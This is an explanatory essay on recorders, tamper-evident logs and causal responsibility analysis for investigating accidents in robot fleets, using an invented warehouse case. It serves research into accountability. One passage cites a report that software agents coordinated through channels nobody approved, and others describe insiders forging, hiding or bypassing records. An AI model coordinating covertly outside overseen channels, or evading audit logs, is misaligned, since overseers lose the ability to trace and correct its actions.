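Aviation has the longest experience with this problem. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) dates the flight recorder to 1958, when larger aircraft began to carry it. Early models stored navigation data and the movements of the pilots' controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 values, including autopilot settings. Cars have a smaller equivalent, the event data recorder, which stores data about a crash. The retention periods in the table for these two recorders come from *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020).

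| Recorder | Main contents | When it stores data | How long it keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flight recorder | Navigation, control positions, autopilot settings, condition of components | Continuously | 17 to 25 hours |
| Car event data recorder | The car's motion and safety systems | Around a trigger such as a collision | As little as 30 seconds |
| Data storage system for automated driving | Changes in who or what is driving; motion, sensor data and images around a collision | At each change, and around a trigger | A defined period, possibly several months |
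| Ethical black box (draft standard) | Sensor readings, motor commands and positions, decisions, users' commands | Every 2 seconds by default, or every 10 for cameras | Until new data fill the storage |

Most of these recorders save space by overwriting their oldest data. In the warehouse, a recorder that kept only 30 seconds would have overwritten its record of the transfer from M to N long before the pallet fell.

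The data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD, is the newest of the four. Vehicles approved under the UN regulation of June 2026 must have one (UN News, 2026). The UN's aim for such recorders is to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver (Doherty, 2021, *Regulatory advances in highly automated driving*). A UN working party accepted that people might also use the data to decide liability, but agreed that this was not the main purpose (GlobalAutoRegs). An investigator therefore cannot assume that the system stores everything she needs to divide responsibility.

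GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists entries including switching automated driving on or off, leaving the conditions the system is built for, and fallback responses. A trigger such as a collision adds a continuous record of the vehicle's motion and what its sensors detected. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction proposed in April that makes images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. Delegates changed the recording specifications again before the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), so the final requirements may differ in detail. For vehicles designed to run without a driver, SAE International's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends 39 data elements that cover what the system "saw" and "did".

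In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the industry associations OICA and CLEPA argue that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for recording if a lorry has to keep the data for several months. They also consider a vehicle's last stop an unreliable sign of a crash and prefer to trigger recording when a collision is detected. Manufacturers have an interest in storing less, but their objection to braking triggers also applies to warehouses, where carts brake for each other all day.

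How often the fleet records also matters. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the German road research institute BASt calculated in September 2026 that recording a car's rotation at least ten times a second would cut the uncertainty about timing from 500 milliseconds to 100. The monitor in the warehouse must halt the aisle within 500 milliseconds of a person entering. If the timing were uncertain by 500 milliseconds, an investigator could not tell whether the monitor met that limit.

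### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in 2017 that every robot should carry its own equivalent of a flight recorder, which they named the ethical black box. A draft standard by Winfield and colleagues describes how to build one for social robots, which interact directly with people. The box can be a separate device or software. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does.

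A fleet could adopt some features of the draft directly. The draft separates the position a motor was told to reach from the position it reached, and an investigator needs that distinction for cart C. It also requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. Each decision has a numerical code and space for a reason. In one example, a wheeled robot turns left and the reason given is "obstacle detected".

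But the draft requires only the time and some housekeeping data in the records of a robot's operation. Sensor readings, motor commands, decisions and the reasons for them are all optional. A vendor could therefore follow the draft and still produce a log that is almost useless to an investigator. A fleet operator who adopts the draft should specify in the contract which fields a vendor must fill.

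The draft also allows only one record of general information per robot, which includes the responsible person and an optional version number. An update could overwrite the number of the version that was running at the time of an accident. The operator should store the version number with each decision, or at least keep a dated list of updates.

The default interval of two seconds is also a problem, because a cart moving at 1.5 metres a second covers three metres between readings. Winfield and colleagues had small, slow robots in mind, and they let designers choose other intervals. For the warehouse, designers should base the interval on the shortest time limit in the duty register.

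### What a recorder for one machine misses in a fleet

The draft standard has a field for the strength of a robot's Wi-Fi signal but none for the messages it exchanges with other robots. An investigator could use the Wi-Fi field to check whether N was online at 14:00, but not whether N received notice of its new role. Vendors may add their own fields, including some for messages, but two vendors might then store the same message in incompatible ways.

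Every message in a fleet needs an identifier. The sender can store the whole message, and each recipient can store the identifier and the time of arrival. The investigator can then follow the monitor role from one machine to the next. If the governance layer sent a notice that never reached N, the transfer failed. If N accepted the role and its images show the worker, but its software detected nobody, N's detection failed. If cart A received a halt from N and did not obey it, she should examine cart A. Without message records, she cannot tell these failures apart.

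Record-keeping is less established for fleets than for single machines. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability in their ten principles for managing AI agents, which are programs that act on their own. They say that practices for systems of several agents are still being researched.

The order of events is hard to establish because every robot has its own clock. Suppose the governance layer's clock reads 14:00:05.200 when it sends the notice, and N's clock, which is behind, reads 14:00:05.050 when the notice arrives. According to the timestamps, N received the notice before the governance layer sent it.

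A counter can correct this, using a method that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published in 1978. Each machine adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the number to its messages. A machine that receives a message sets its own counter to one more than the larger of the two numbers. If the governance layer's counter stands at 41 when it sends the notice, and N's stands at 17, N's counter jumps to 42. Whenever one event could have influenced another through messages, the earlier event has the lower number:

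if *a* could have influenced *b*, then counter(*a*) < counter(*b*)

A lower number does not always mean an earlier event. If carts A and B never exchanged a message, their pushes may still have different numbers, but the investigator cannot tell from those numbers which cart pushed first. That requires clocks that agree closely, so the fleet should synchronise its clocks and record how far apart they were.

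In a sample log in the draft standard, a user's "Halt" and "Run" commands mistakenly have the same timestamp, although the records between them span ten seconds. The draft numbers records in the order they are written, so a reader can tell that "Run" came later. Without those numbers, the reader could not tell whether the user's last command was to halt or to run.

Rules for car recorders make it even harder to compare records from different machines. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes wording that excludes a vehicle's identity and location, and the date and time of the event, from the regulation on event data recorders. This protects drivers' privacy and does little harm if investigators can examine the damaged car. In a fleet, the same omission would make it nearly impossible to match one robot's record to another's.

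### Recording a duty that nobody performed

N's failure to halt the aisle is the hardest thing to record, because robots normally log their actions and N did nothing. In their framework for accident investigation, Winfield and colleagues call such an omission an "unevent", something that should have happened but did not.

In an invented case, an elderly woman named Rose falls at home and her robot does not raise the alarm. The robot's log contains no trace of the fall, but it does record repeated losses of connection to the hub that relays data from the sensors in her home, and the robot's spoken requests for help with the connection. The investigators can explain the missing alarm from these entries, because the robot needed the hub both to detect a fall and to report it.

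A fleet can record omissions if it uses the duty register while it runs. When a person enters the aisle, a program opens an entry listing the duty to halt, the robot that holds the role and a deadline half a second later. The program closes the entry if a halt arrives by then and otherwise marks the duty as missed. A sensor at the aisle's entrance or another robot's camera must also be able to trigger the entry, because if N fails to detect the worker, it will not register that the duty has begun.

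The fleet must also store regular signals from N and from the recorder to confirm that both were working. Otherwise, a gap in the log could mean either that N did nothing or that the recorder lost the record of N's actions.

A missed duty is a useful trigger for saving more detailed data. Other possible triggers are a falling load, a command that a robot refuses, and an order that a barrier blocks. Using blocked orders as a trigger would have saved the data about cart C, which no collision detector would have detected. The machine that detects a trigger should signal every nearby robot to save its recent data, because N has no impact of its own to detect and M left the role twenty minutes earlier.

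### The RoboTIPS mock accident

The RoboTIPS project tested an ethical black box by staging an accident and having people investigate it. Its researchers had planned scenarios with a robot for assisted living, a toy robot and an autonomous vehicle. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift.

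Volunteers acted out the scenario in Bristol in February 2024. The six characters were Paul, who wore the exoskeleton and stacked boxes in a warehouse; his co-worker Mike; a second supervisor; a senior manager; a paramedic; and an expert from the manufacturer. In the story, Paul and Mike scuffle and Mike falls. Paul goes back to work alone, against advice, and a box falls on his face. Each actor knew only their own part beforehand, except the volunteer playing Paul, who needed to know the safety arrangements. Two more volunteers, who knew the type of robot involved but not the story, arrived afterwards as investigators.

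The black box stored 12 values once a second, including signals from muscle sensors and the position of each elbow. The investigators inspected the scene, interviewed all six characters and then examined the log.

The log was most useful for the second accident. The manager thought Paul had been too upset to control the exoskeleton properly, but Paul said it had stopped responding. Every value in the log dropped to zero at the moment he fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the researchers had cut the power as part of the scenario. The log corrected the manager's account, but Paul had still broken a safety rule by working without a supervisor.

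The scuffle was harder to resolve. Mike said that Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denied. The log showed no arm movement at that time, which supported Paul. But a fault that day had stopped the muscle sensor data from being recorded, so the investigators could reach only a low-confidence conclusion.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers designed both the recorder and the accident, and a total loss of power is about the easiest fault to find in a log. No second team investigated without the log, so the exercise doesn't show how much the log helped. It also involved only one machine, so the investigators didn't have to trace messages between robots or compare their clocks.

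The accidental fault, in which part of the recorder failed and nobody noticed in time, is probably the most useful result for a fleet. The investigators recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors, and a warehouse could similarly delay each shift until every recorder passes a check. The warehouse should also use different codes for a loss of power, a lost connection and a broken sensor, since any of them might produce a row of zeros. The UN experts on vehicle recorders agreed wording for power and communication failures in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

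### What EU law requires

EU law requires some recording but specifies little about what the records must contain. Article 12 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during use. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act gives a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Where it covers a cart, it leaves the choice of fields largely to the vendor.

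The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. If a machine's behaviour can evolve by itself, the system must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. Both sets of data serve only to show a national authority that the machine complies with the regulation.

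The one-year rule would not apply to a cart with a fixed program. Neither law specifies fields for messages between robots. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, so an operator should check the current consolidated texts before setting retention periods.

### How much to store and for how long

Storing the coordination between robots is cheap. If each of 100 robots sends 50 messages of one kilobyte a minute, the fleet produces:

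100 × 50 × 1 kB × 1,440 minutes = 7.2 GB a day

Receipts add little to this. If every message goes to ten robots and each receipt takes 50 bytes, the receipts need another 3.6 GB, while storing the full message again at each recipient would need 72 GB.

Video is far larger. One camera at 5 megabits a second produces 0.625 megabytes a second, so 100 robots with one camera each produce:

100 × 0.625 MB × 86,400 seconds = 5.4 TB a day

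A year of messages would take up about 2.6 TB, slightly less than half a day of video does. An operator therefore has no good technical reason to delete messages, role changes or human commands after a few days. A sensible minimum is a year for these records and five years for software versions and rules, which investigators need to rerun old decisions.

Each robot can keep the last 24 hours of video, which takes 54 GB, and overwrite older footage unless a trigger occurs. A clip covering seven seconds on either side of the pallet's fall might show the pushes but would miss the transfer of the monitor role, so a fleet needs longer clips. Saving video from A, B, C, M and N from 25 minutes before the fall to five minutes after it would take about 5.6 GB in total. Ten such incidents a day would take around 1% of the space needed for continuous video.

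These sums leave out backup copies and other sensors, such as laser scanners, which can produce more data than a camera. If a drone in a group crashes or disappears, its log may be lost. The other drones should therefore hold copies of its recent messages, which, unlike its video, are small enough to send during a flight. After an injury, the operator should stop overwriting any relevant data and keep it until every claim has ended.

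### Privacy of workers and bystanders

A record detailed enough for an accident investigation is also detailed enough for monitoring people at work. An employer could use the carts' positions and detections to reconstruct how long a worker spent in each aisle. It could also use the timestamps that protect a supervisor from unfair blame after an accident to measure how fast he works every day.

Aviation accident investigators have dealt with a similar conflict by separating safety investigations from discipline. Winfield and colleagues note in their framework that information from major investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. Companies in safety-critical industries often apply a similar rule to their own safety teams so that staff will talk openly. A fleet's record cannot have quite the same protection if courts and insurers need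 it to decide who was responsible. But an operator can still agree with the workforce not to use the record for pay, targets or routine discipline.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations collect only the personal data that a stated purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary. This favours keeping video briefly and messages between machines for longer, which is also cheaper. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, lists the protection of personal data among the standards that the UN's recorders for automated driving must meet. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a standard interface should make the data easy to retrieve, but data protection can restrict who sees when somebody switched automated driving on or off.

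Bystanders have less say than workers. Pedestrians filmed by a robotaxi and visitors walking through the warehouse have usually not agreed to be recorded. Blurring faces in stored video would help, but it could destroy evidence, because an investigator may have to run N's software on the original images to find out whether N should have detected the worker. The operator can keep the originals encrypted for the short period before they are overwritten, and give engineers blurred copies for everyday work. It can also record the supervisor under a code and store the list of names separately, for use only after an injury or a serious near miss.

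## Making the record hold up when the parties disagree

After the warehouse accident, the operator holds most of the evidence and is also under suspicion. A single entry showing whether N accepted the monitor role could help decide whether the operator or N's vendor has to pay. The operator therefore has a motive to change or lose an entry, and so do the vendors, who control the logs inside their own robots.

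*Practical accountability for distributed systems*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, describes this problem in computer networks. When several organisations each run part of a system, usually none of them can monitor the whole, and they may be competitors reluctant to share information. An insurer or a court then has to decide whom to believe using logs that an employee with the right password could have edited.

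### Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, but its software did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (about six metres).

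Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, employees described the crash in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although it had to cover what happened after the crash, and so did a further report ten days after the crash.

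In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and submit a plan for better reporting (Fortune, 2024). It would also have to meet the regulator every quarter for at least two years (Motor Authority, 2024). In November, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. It accepted a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors, who can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. California had already revoked Cruise's driverless permit after the crash, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* mentions a separate settlement with the state's utilities commission.

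Cruise misled NHTSA through its summary, which a tamper-proof recorder would not have prevented. Prosecutors did not accuse the company of altering the video, and according to NHTSA's consent order, the agency received a full copy before the written report arrived. Secure records would matter more if the regulator had no copy, because they would make it risky for a company to hand over a shortened video.

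A fleet accident is easier to summarize misleadingly because it produces thousands of log entries instead of one short video. A regulator could require a company to cite the entries behind each statement in its report and to account for every entry from the first alarm until all the robots have stopped. That rule works only if outsiders can check who wrote the entries, in what order, and whether any are missing.

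### Who wrote an entry, and in what order

Digital signatures show who wrote an entry. Each principal has a private key, which it uses to sign its messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If someone changes one character of N's acceptance of the monitor role, the signature no longer matches, and only someone with N's private key can make a new one. The operator should not create the keys for the vendors' robots, because it could keep copies and sign in their names. Each vendor can instead create the private key inside its robot and give the other companies only the public key.

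Signatures do not show whether someone has removed an entry or changed the order. For that, the recorder uses a hash, a short value that a standard formula computes from any amount of data. The common formula SHA-256 gives 32 bytes, and finding two different inputs with the same result is not practically possible. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the one before:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

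Suppose the governance layer's log contains a fault report, then the decision to replace M, then the notice to N. If someone edits the fault report, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored with the decision. Removing the decision or swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

Establishing the order of messages between robots takes another step. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system for investigating fleet accidents in which every message must cite the hashes of the messages it acts on. If N's acceptance contains the hash of the notice, N must have written the acceptance after the notice existed, whatever the robots' clocks showed. Lamport's counters give a similar order, but a vendor could program its robot to attach a false number.

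A serious weakness of a chain is that someone who controls the whole log can edit an old entry, recompute every later hash and sign the results again with their own key. The new chain is consistent, so only a person who kept one of the old hashes can detect the change.

### Proving that one message belongs to the record

A Merkle tree makes it practical for outsiders to keep such a hash. It summarises a batch of messages in a single value called the root. The recorder hashes each message, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value is left. For four messages:

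root = H( H(H(*m*₁), H(*m*₂)), H(H(*m*₃), H(*m*₄)) )

An insurer who holds the root can check *m*₃ with only two other values, H(*m*₄) and the combined hash of *m*₁ and *m*₂. She hashes *m*₃, combines the result with H(*m*₄), and then combines that result with the other value. If the final result matches the root, *m*₃ was in the recorder's original batch.

Doubling the number of messages adds only one hash to the proof. At the rate assumed for the storage estimate, 100 robots send 7.2 million messages a day. If the recorder makes one tree a day, the tree needs 23 levels:

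2²² ≈ 4.2 million < 7.2 million < 2²³ ≈ 8.4 million

23 hashes × 32 bytes = 736 bytes

The operator can therefore prove that the notice to N was among the day's 7.2 gigabytes of messages by supplying the notice and less than a kilobyte of hashes. The proof does not reveal the text of any other message, so a vendor can check it without reading its competitors' data.

But a single root per day would give the operator until midnight to rewrite the record of an accident that happened at 14:20. If the recorder makes a root every minute, each batch holds 5,000 messages and a proof needs 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. The day's 1,440 roots take up 46 kilobytes. Each root should also cover the previous one, so that nobody can remove a minute of messages without breaking the sequence.

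### Missing entries and outside witnesses

A proof that one message is in the record does not reveal messages the operator has not produced. Delivery receipts help fill this gap. When N receives the notice, it signs a receipt that contains the notice's hash. If the notice later disappears from the record, the receipt still shows that it existed. If the record contains the notice but no receipt, the investigator need only determine whether the notice never arrived or N failed to acknowledge it.

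Outside witnesses make it possible to detect an operator who rewrites the whole log. In one version of Audita, the operator, the vendors and the insurer all sign each root and keep a copy. If the operator later edits the log, its root will no longer match the copies the others hold. The operator also cannot show one history to the insurer and another to the regulator. Du and Chen assume that a majority of the witnesses are honest, so the operator's subsidiaries should not make up the majority.

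The witnesses need only the roots, and the record can store hashes in place of video or personal details. The operator can then delete a video on schedule without breaking the chain. The hash still proves that the video existed, and an investigator can use it to check any surviving copy. The operator should give the witnesses its deletion schedule in advance so that they can tell a routine deletion from a suspicious one.

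### PeerReview and its successors

Most of these techniques are older than the fleets they are now needed for. In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) combined signed messages and tamper-evident logs in a system that finds faulty computers in a network. Their earlier paper, *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, aimed to resolve "he-said-she-said situations" in which two machines each report that the other is failing.

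In PeerReview, each machine keeps a signed log of the messages it sends and receives. Any other machine can request this log and replay it through a reference copy of the software, which defines correct behaviour. If the copy sends a different message from the one in the log, the log proves the fault. If the messages match, the owner of the accused machine can use the log as a defence.

Some faults appear only when someone compares two logs. In an example by Haeberlen and colleagues, a server with 10 units of storage can promise 8 to one client and 5 to another, and each client sees a valid reply. The warehouse's list of claimed loads could fail in the same way by granting one pallet to both cart A and cart B. Each cart's log would show a valid claim, so an investigator would need both logs to find the error.

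PeerReview also distinguishes machines it has exposed as faulty from those it only suspects. If N does not acknowledge the notice, the other machines can only suspect N, because the network may have delayed the message. They stop suspecting N if it acknowledges the notice later. This rule protects N's vendor from a false accusation. However, PeerReview guarantees only that machines detect a fault eventually, after it has affected one of them, so it cannot replace the monitor's half-second limit.

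Replay is harder for robots than for the file-sharing, email and broadcasting systems on which Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview. Replay requires software that always gives the same output for the same input. A vendor may also refuse to give its software to competitors, in which case an independent laboratory could hold the reference copy. Message traffic is another constraint, because it grows with the square of the number of machines if PeerReview has to catch every fault. Doubling a fleet from 100 robots to 200 would then quadruple the traffic. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault cuts this growth sharply.

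*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies similar methods to software agents that carry out long series of tasks. It focuses on making the log credible to strangers rather than on replaying the agents' software. The recorder publishes its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single company can easily rewrite.

Researchers altered a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions and checked which layers of protection revealed the tampering. Plain logging revealed none of it.

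| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain failed only for the last entry, which has no later entry to reveal a change. The bottom row is the most important for a dispute between companies, because a company can show different histories to different people and still pass every internal check, since each version of the log is consistent by itself. These percentages follow from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended and does not estimate how often people would catch real fraud.

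Protecting the record adds little time or storage per event. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Preparing a root for the blockchain could take about 30 milliseconds, so a robot with half a second to halt an aisle should leave that work to another process. Assuming particular fees, publishing 1,000 roots would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, but $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A warehouse that published a root every minute would therefore pay about $3.30 a day on the low-cost network or $9,900 a day on Ethereum.

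The warehouse probably doesn't need a blockchain, because the operator and vendors have contracts that can name the witnesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a shared log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on whom to trust, and they did not test their system against those alternatives. Publishing roots is more useful when robotaxis from two companies with no contract between them collide.

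The recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, which would suit a warehouse. The operator can show an investigator three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it, so this protects workers' data only if the operator guards that key.

Such protection was still rare in 2026. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed existing approaches for software agents and found only two with tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The paper grades records on four levels, from no protection through append-only storage and hash chains to signatures. An operator could require the top grade in its contracts, but it should also require outside witnesses, because a company that signs its own log can also sign a rewritten one. Delay is a poor reason to go without this protection, since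 checking each action beforehand and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in the paper's tests.

### Audita's tampering tests

Audita connects the protected record to the analysis of responsibility. It sorts evidence into three groups. Certified messages pass every check, suspect messages fail at least one, and missing messages are those that a receipt, a citation or a sealed batch refers to but nobody can find. The analysis uses only certified messages, and missing ones make its conclusions less definite.

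Du and Chen tested a signed record on simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. They added the same forged messages to the signed record and to a copy with identical text but no signatures or seals. The forgeries did not change the verdict on the signed record, but on the unsigned copy they caused an innocent party to be blamed in all 450 probes.

The first result is true almost by definition, because the system ignores any message that fails its checks, and Du and Chen call the underlying guarantee a "mechanism check". The second result is more informative because it shows that a correct method of assigning responsibility does not protect against a false log. But real companies have passwords, backups and access controls, so their logs would usually be harder to forge than the unprotected copy in this test.

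Deletions are harder to handle because no signature can bring back a lost message. Audita therefore gives a range of responsibility instead of one number. Suppose the record contains push commands from carts A and B, and each cart's degree of responsibility is ½ because either push was enough. If someone deletes B's command, the investigator can no longer rule out that A acted alone, so A's range becomes ½ to 1. The lower end stays at ½, so the lost evidence does not support a firmer accusation against A's vendor. In 450 deletion tests, the range always included the true value, and the system flagged every deletion and identified the author of the missing message.

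B's vendor could still gain from the missing command. Without it or any other evidence of B's push, B's range would run from 0 to ½, and a court that demanded certainty might not hold the vendor responsible. The flag is useful only if someone acts on it, so a contract could require a company that loses its own sealed entries to accept the upper end of its range, much as the new EU liability rules presume a defect when a producer withholds evidence.

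An insider can also implicate an innocent party without altering the record. Suppose B's vendor programs B to push dangerously whenever A sends a routine message, and to cite that message as the reason. Every signature is genuine, and A's message did trigger the push. Du and Chen staged attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents and made an innocent party causally involved every time. The system never classified that party as culpable, because the party had broken none of its declared duties. The protection therefore depends on the duty register as well as the signatures.

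### What cryptography cannot detect

A signature shows which key signed a statement, not whether the statement is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The three fault reports against M could be validly signed and still be wrong, and so could a message from N that the aisle is empty. An investigator needs an independent source, such as another robot's camera, to find such errors.

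Stolen keys defeat signatures more directly. Someone with N's private key could sign an acceptance of the monitor role that N never sent, and the record would attribute it to N. Du and Chen assume that nobody steals a key. Bindschaedler and colleagues promise only that if an attacker takes over the recording computer, the entries that witnesses have already sealed remain reliable, not later ones. Vendors can reduce the risk by storing keys in chips that are hard to read. They can also tell the witnesses as soon as they suspect a theft, so that the investigator knows from which minute to distrust N's signatures.

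Cryptography also cannot reveal an event that never entered the record. If an engineer plugs a laptop into cart A and changes its route, or a robot's software skips the recorder, the event produces no hash, so checking the hashes will not show that anything is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest protected hardware that proves to outsiders that the recording software is unmodified. This makes the recorder harder to bypass, though an attacker could still use a connection that the hardware does not cover.

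Robots can also influence each other outside the recorded channel. Carts A and B might communicate by direct radio, or each might respond to how the pallet moves when the other pushes it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes how, in 2026, groups of software agents with no permitted way to coordinate did so through channels nobody had approved.

When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel, the analysis missed 0.157 of the responsibility. In 1,200 simulated cases, it understated some contributors' responsibility but never overstated anyone's. The loss could be larger in practice, because a company that wanted to hide something would hide the most damaging messages. An investigator who clears a cart based on the record should therefore say which channels the record covered. She can also compare the carts' movements with their messages. If two carts repeatedly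 start pushing within milliseconds of each other and no recorded message or shared schedule explains it, she should look for another connection between them.

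## Working out who was responsible for an incident

With a record that the parties accept, an investigator can work out who contributed to the accident and how much. Du and Chen's method for Audita has six steps. The investigator declares the outcome, collects the events that led to it and discards commands whose effect never arrived. She then tests which changes would have prevented the outcome, grades each principal's contribution and checks who breached a duty. She examines causes before duties because a principal may have breached a duty without affecting the outcome, or acted decisively without breaking any rule.

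### Collecting the candidates

The outcome must be a condition that the record can show to be true at a particular moment, such as "the pallet struck a person" rather than "the aisle was unsafe". In their simulated facility, Du and Chen defined the outcome as a person and a robot being less than 0.5 metres apart. A near miss or a ruined batch of goods can also be the outcome, and the choice affects who appears in the verdict. The order to cart C contributed nothing to the injury, but it would matter a great deal if the outcome were "the fleet assigned one load to several carts". The method does not cover harm that builds up over months, such as a strained back, because it does not occur at a particular moment.

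The investigator starts from the carts' pushes and follows the citations in Audita's messages backwards. She also lists the duties in force at the time, because a halt command that was never sent left no message to follow. She traces N's duty to halt the aisle back to the decision that gave N the role twenty minutes earlier. She treats every unmet duty as a candidate cause, as she does every push. She counts an omission only if the register contains a duty to act, since otherwise every robot in the building that could have blocked the aisle would be a candidate.

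She then applies what Du and Chen call the production gate. Each command in the record states the effect its author intended, and she checks whether this effect occurred and helped cause the outcome. A and B both moved the pallet, so their pushes pass. C never touched it, so she discards the order to C, although whoever gave it may still have breached a duty. This step depends on the separate record of commands and effects, because the messages could look the same if a lockout had disabled B. Discarding candidates early also saves time, because each extra candidate makes the search for causes take about twice as long.

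### Testing what would have changed the outcome

The everyday test, whether the harm would have happened without the act, clears both A and B. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a better test for actual causation, which means the causation of one particular event. It requires a model that lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for each one that depends on others. For the warehouse, the main equation is:

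injury = (A pushes or B pushes) and nobody halts the aisle

A set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if X and the outcome both happened, if changing X would have prevented the outcome, and if no smaller set would do. While she changes X, the investigator may hold some other variables W fixed, but only at the values they actually had. In symbols, the condition about prevention is:

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬outcome

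Here x′ is a value that X did not have, and w stands for the values that W did have.

If A had not pushed, B would still have tipped the pallet, so A's push is not a cause by itself. Removing both pushes prevents the injury, so the two pushes together are a cause and each is part of it. N's failure to halt the carts is a cause by itself, because a timely halt would have stopped both. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. The strike and the match are a joint cause, like the two pushes, if either alone would have started the fire, but each is a cause by itself if the fire needed both.

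Holding variables fixed is useful when one act causes an outcome that another act would otherwise have caused. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy clearly broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw. Halpern adds a variable for whether Billy's rock hit the bottle and holds it at its actual value, "no". The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, whichever variables are held at their actual values. Similarly, if one cart tipped a pallet just before a second cart would have, the second cart's action would not be a cause.

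Lawyers have a similar test, Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. A's push passes because the push and the missing halt were sufficient together, and the missing halt alone would not have been. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this test with the one based on equations. Du and Chen prove that the two tests identify the same contributors in models like the warehouse one, where an additional dangerous act or omission can never prevent the harm. A court could therefore recognise the result.

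The equation might be wrong, so the investigator also reruns the incident with the suspected cause changed. She reports the cause only if the risk of injury falls by at least a margin declared beforehand. If the suspected cause is an omission, she adds the act that the duty required. For N, that act is a halt half a second after the worker enters. If the carts could not have stopped even then, N's omission did not contribute to the injury. For the supervisor, the act is a stop command after ten seconds. If the pallet would already have fallen by then, his delay was not a cause.

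### The degree of responsibility

An answer of "cause" or "not a cause" treats someone whose act decided the outcome like someone whose act hardly mattered. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore grade causes:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

The number *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before one vote can decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, no other change is needed, so each voter in the majority has a degree of 1 and the other five have 0. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

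Audita calculates the grade from Halpern's later definition:

ρ = 1 / (|X\*| + |W\*|)

|X\*| is the number of events in a minimal cause, and |W\*| is the number of variables held fixed. In the 11–0 election, six voters must switch to change the winner, so X\* has six members and the grade is again 1/6. A principal that belongs to several causes receives its highest grade. This prevents a vendor from lowering its cart's grade by splitting one command into several messages.

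The production gate also raises Suzy's grade from ½ to 1, because it excludes Billy's throw before the grading. Without the gate, the formula would count one cause and one fixed variable, which gives ½. Chockler and Halpern can also arrive at either value, depending on whether they allow an imagined case in which Billy throws with perfect aim and still misses.

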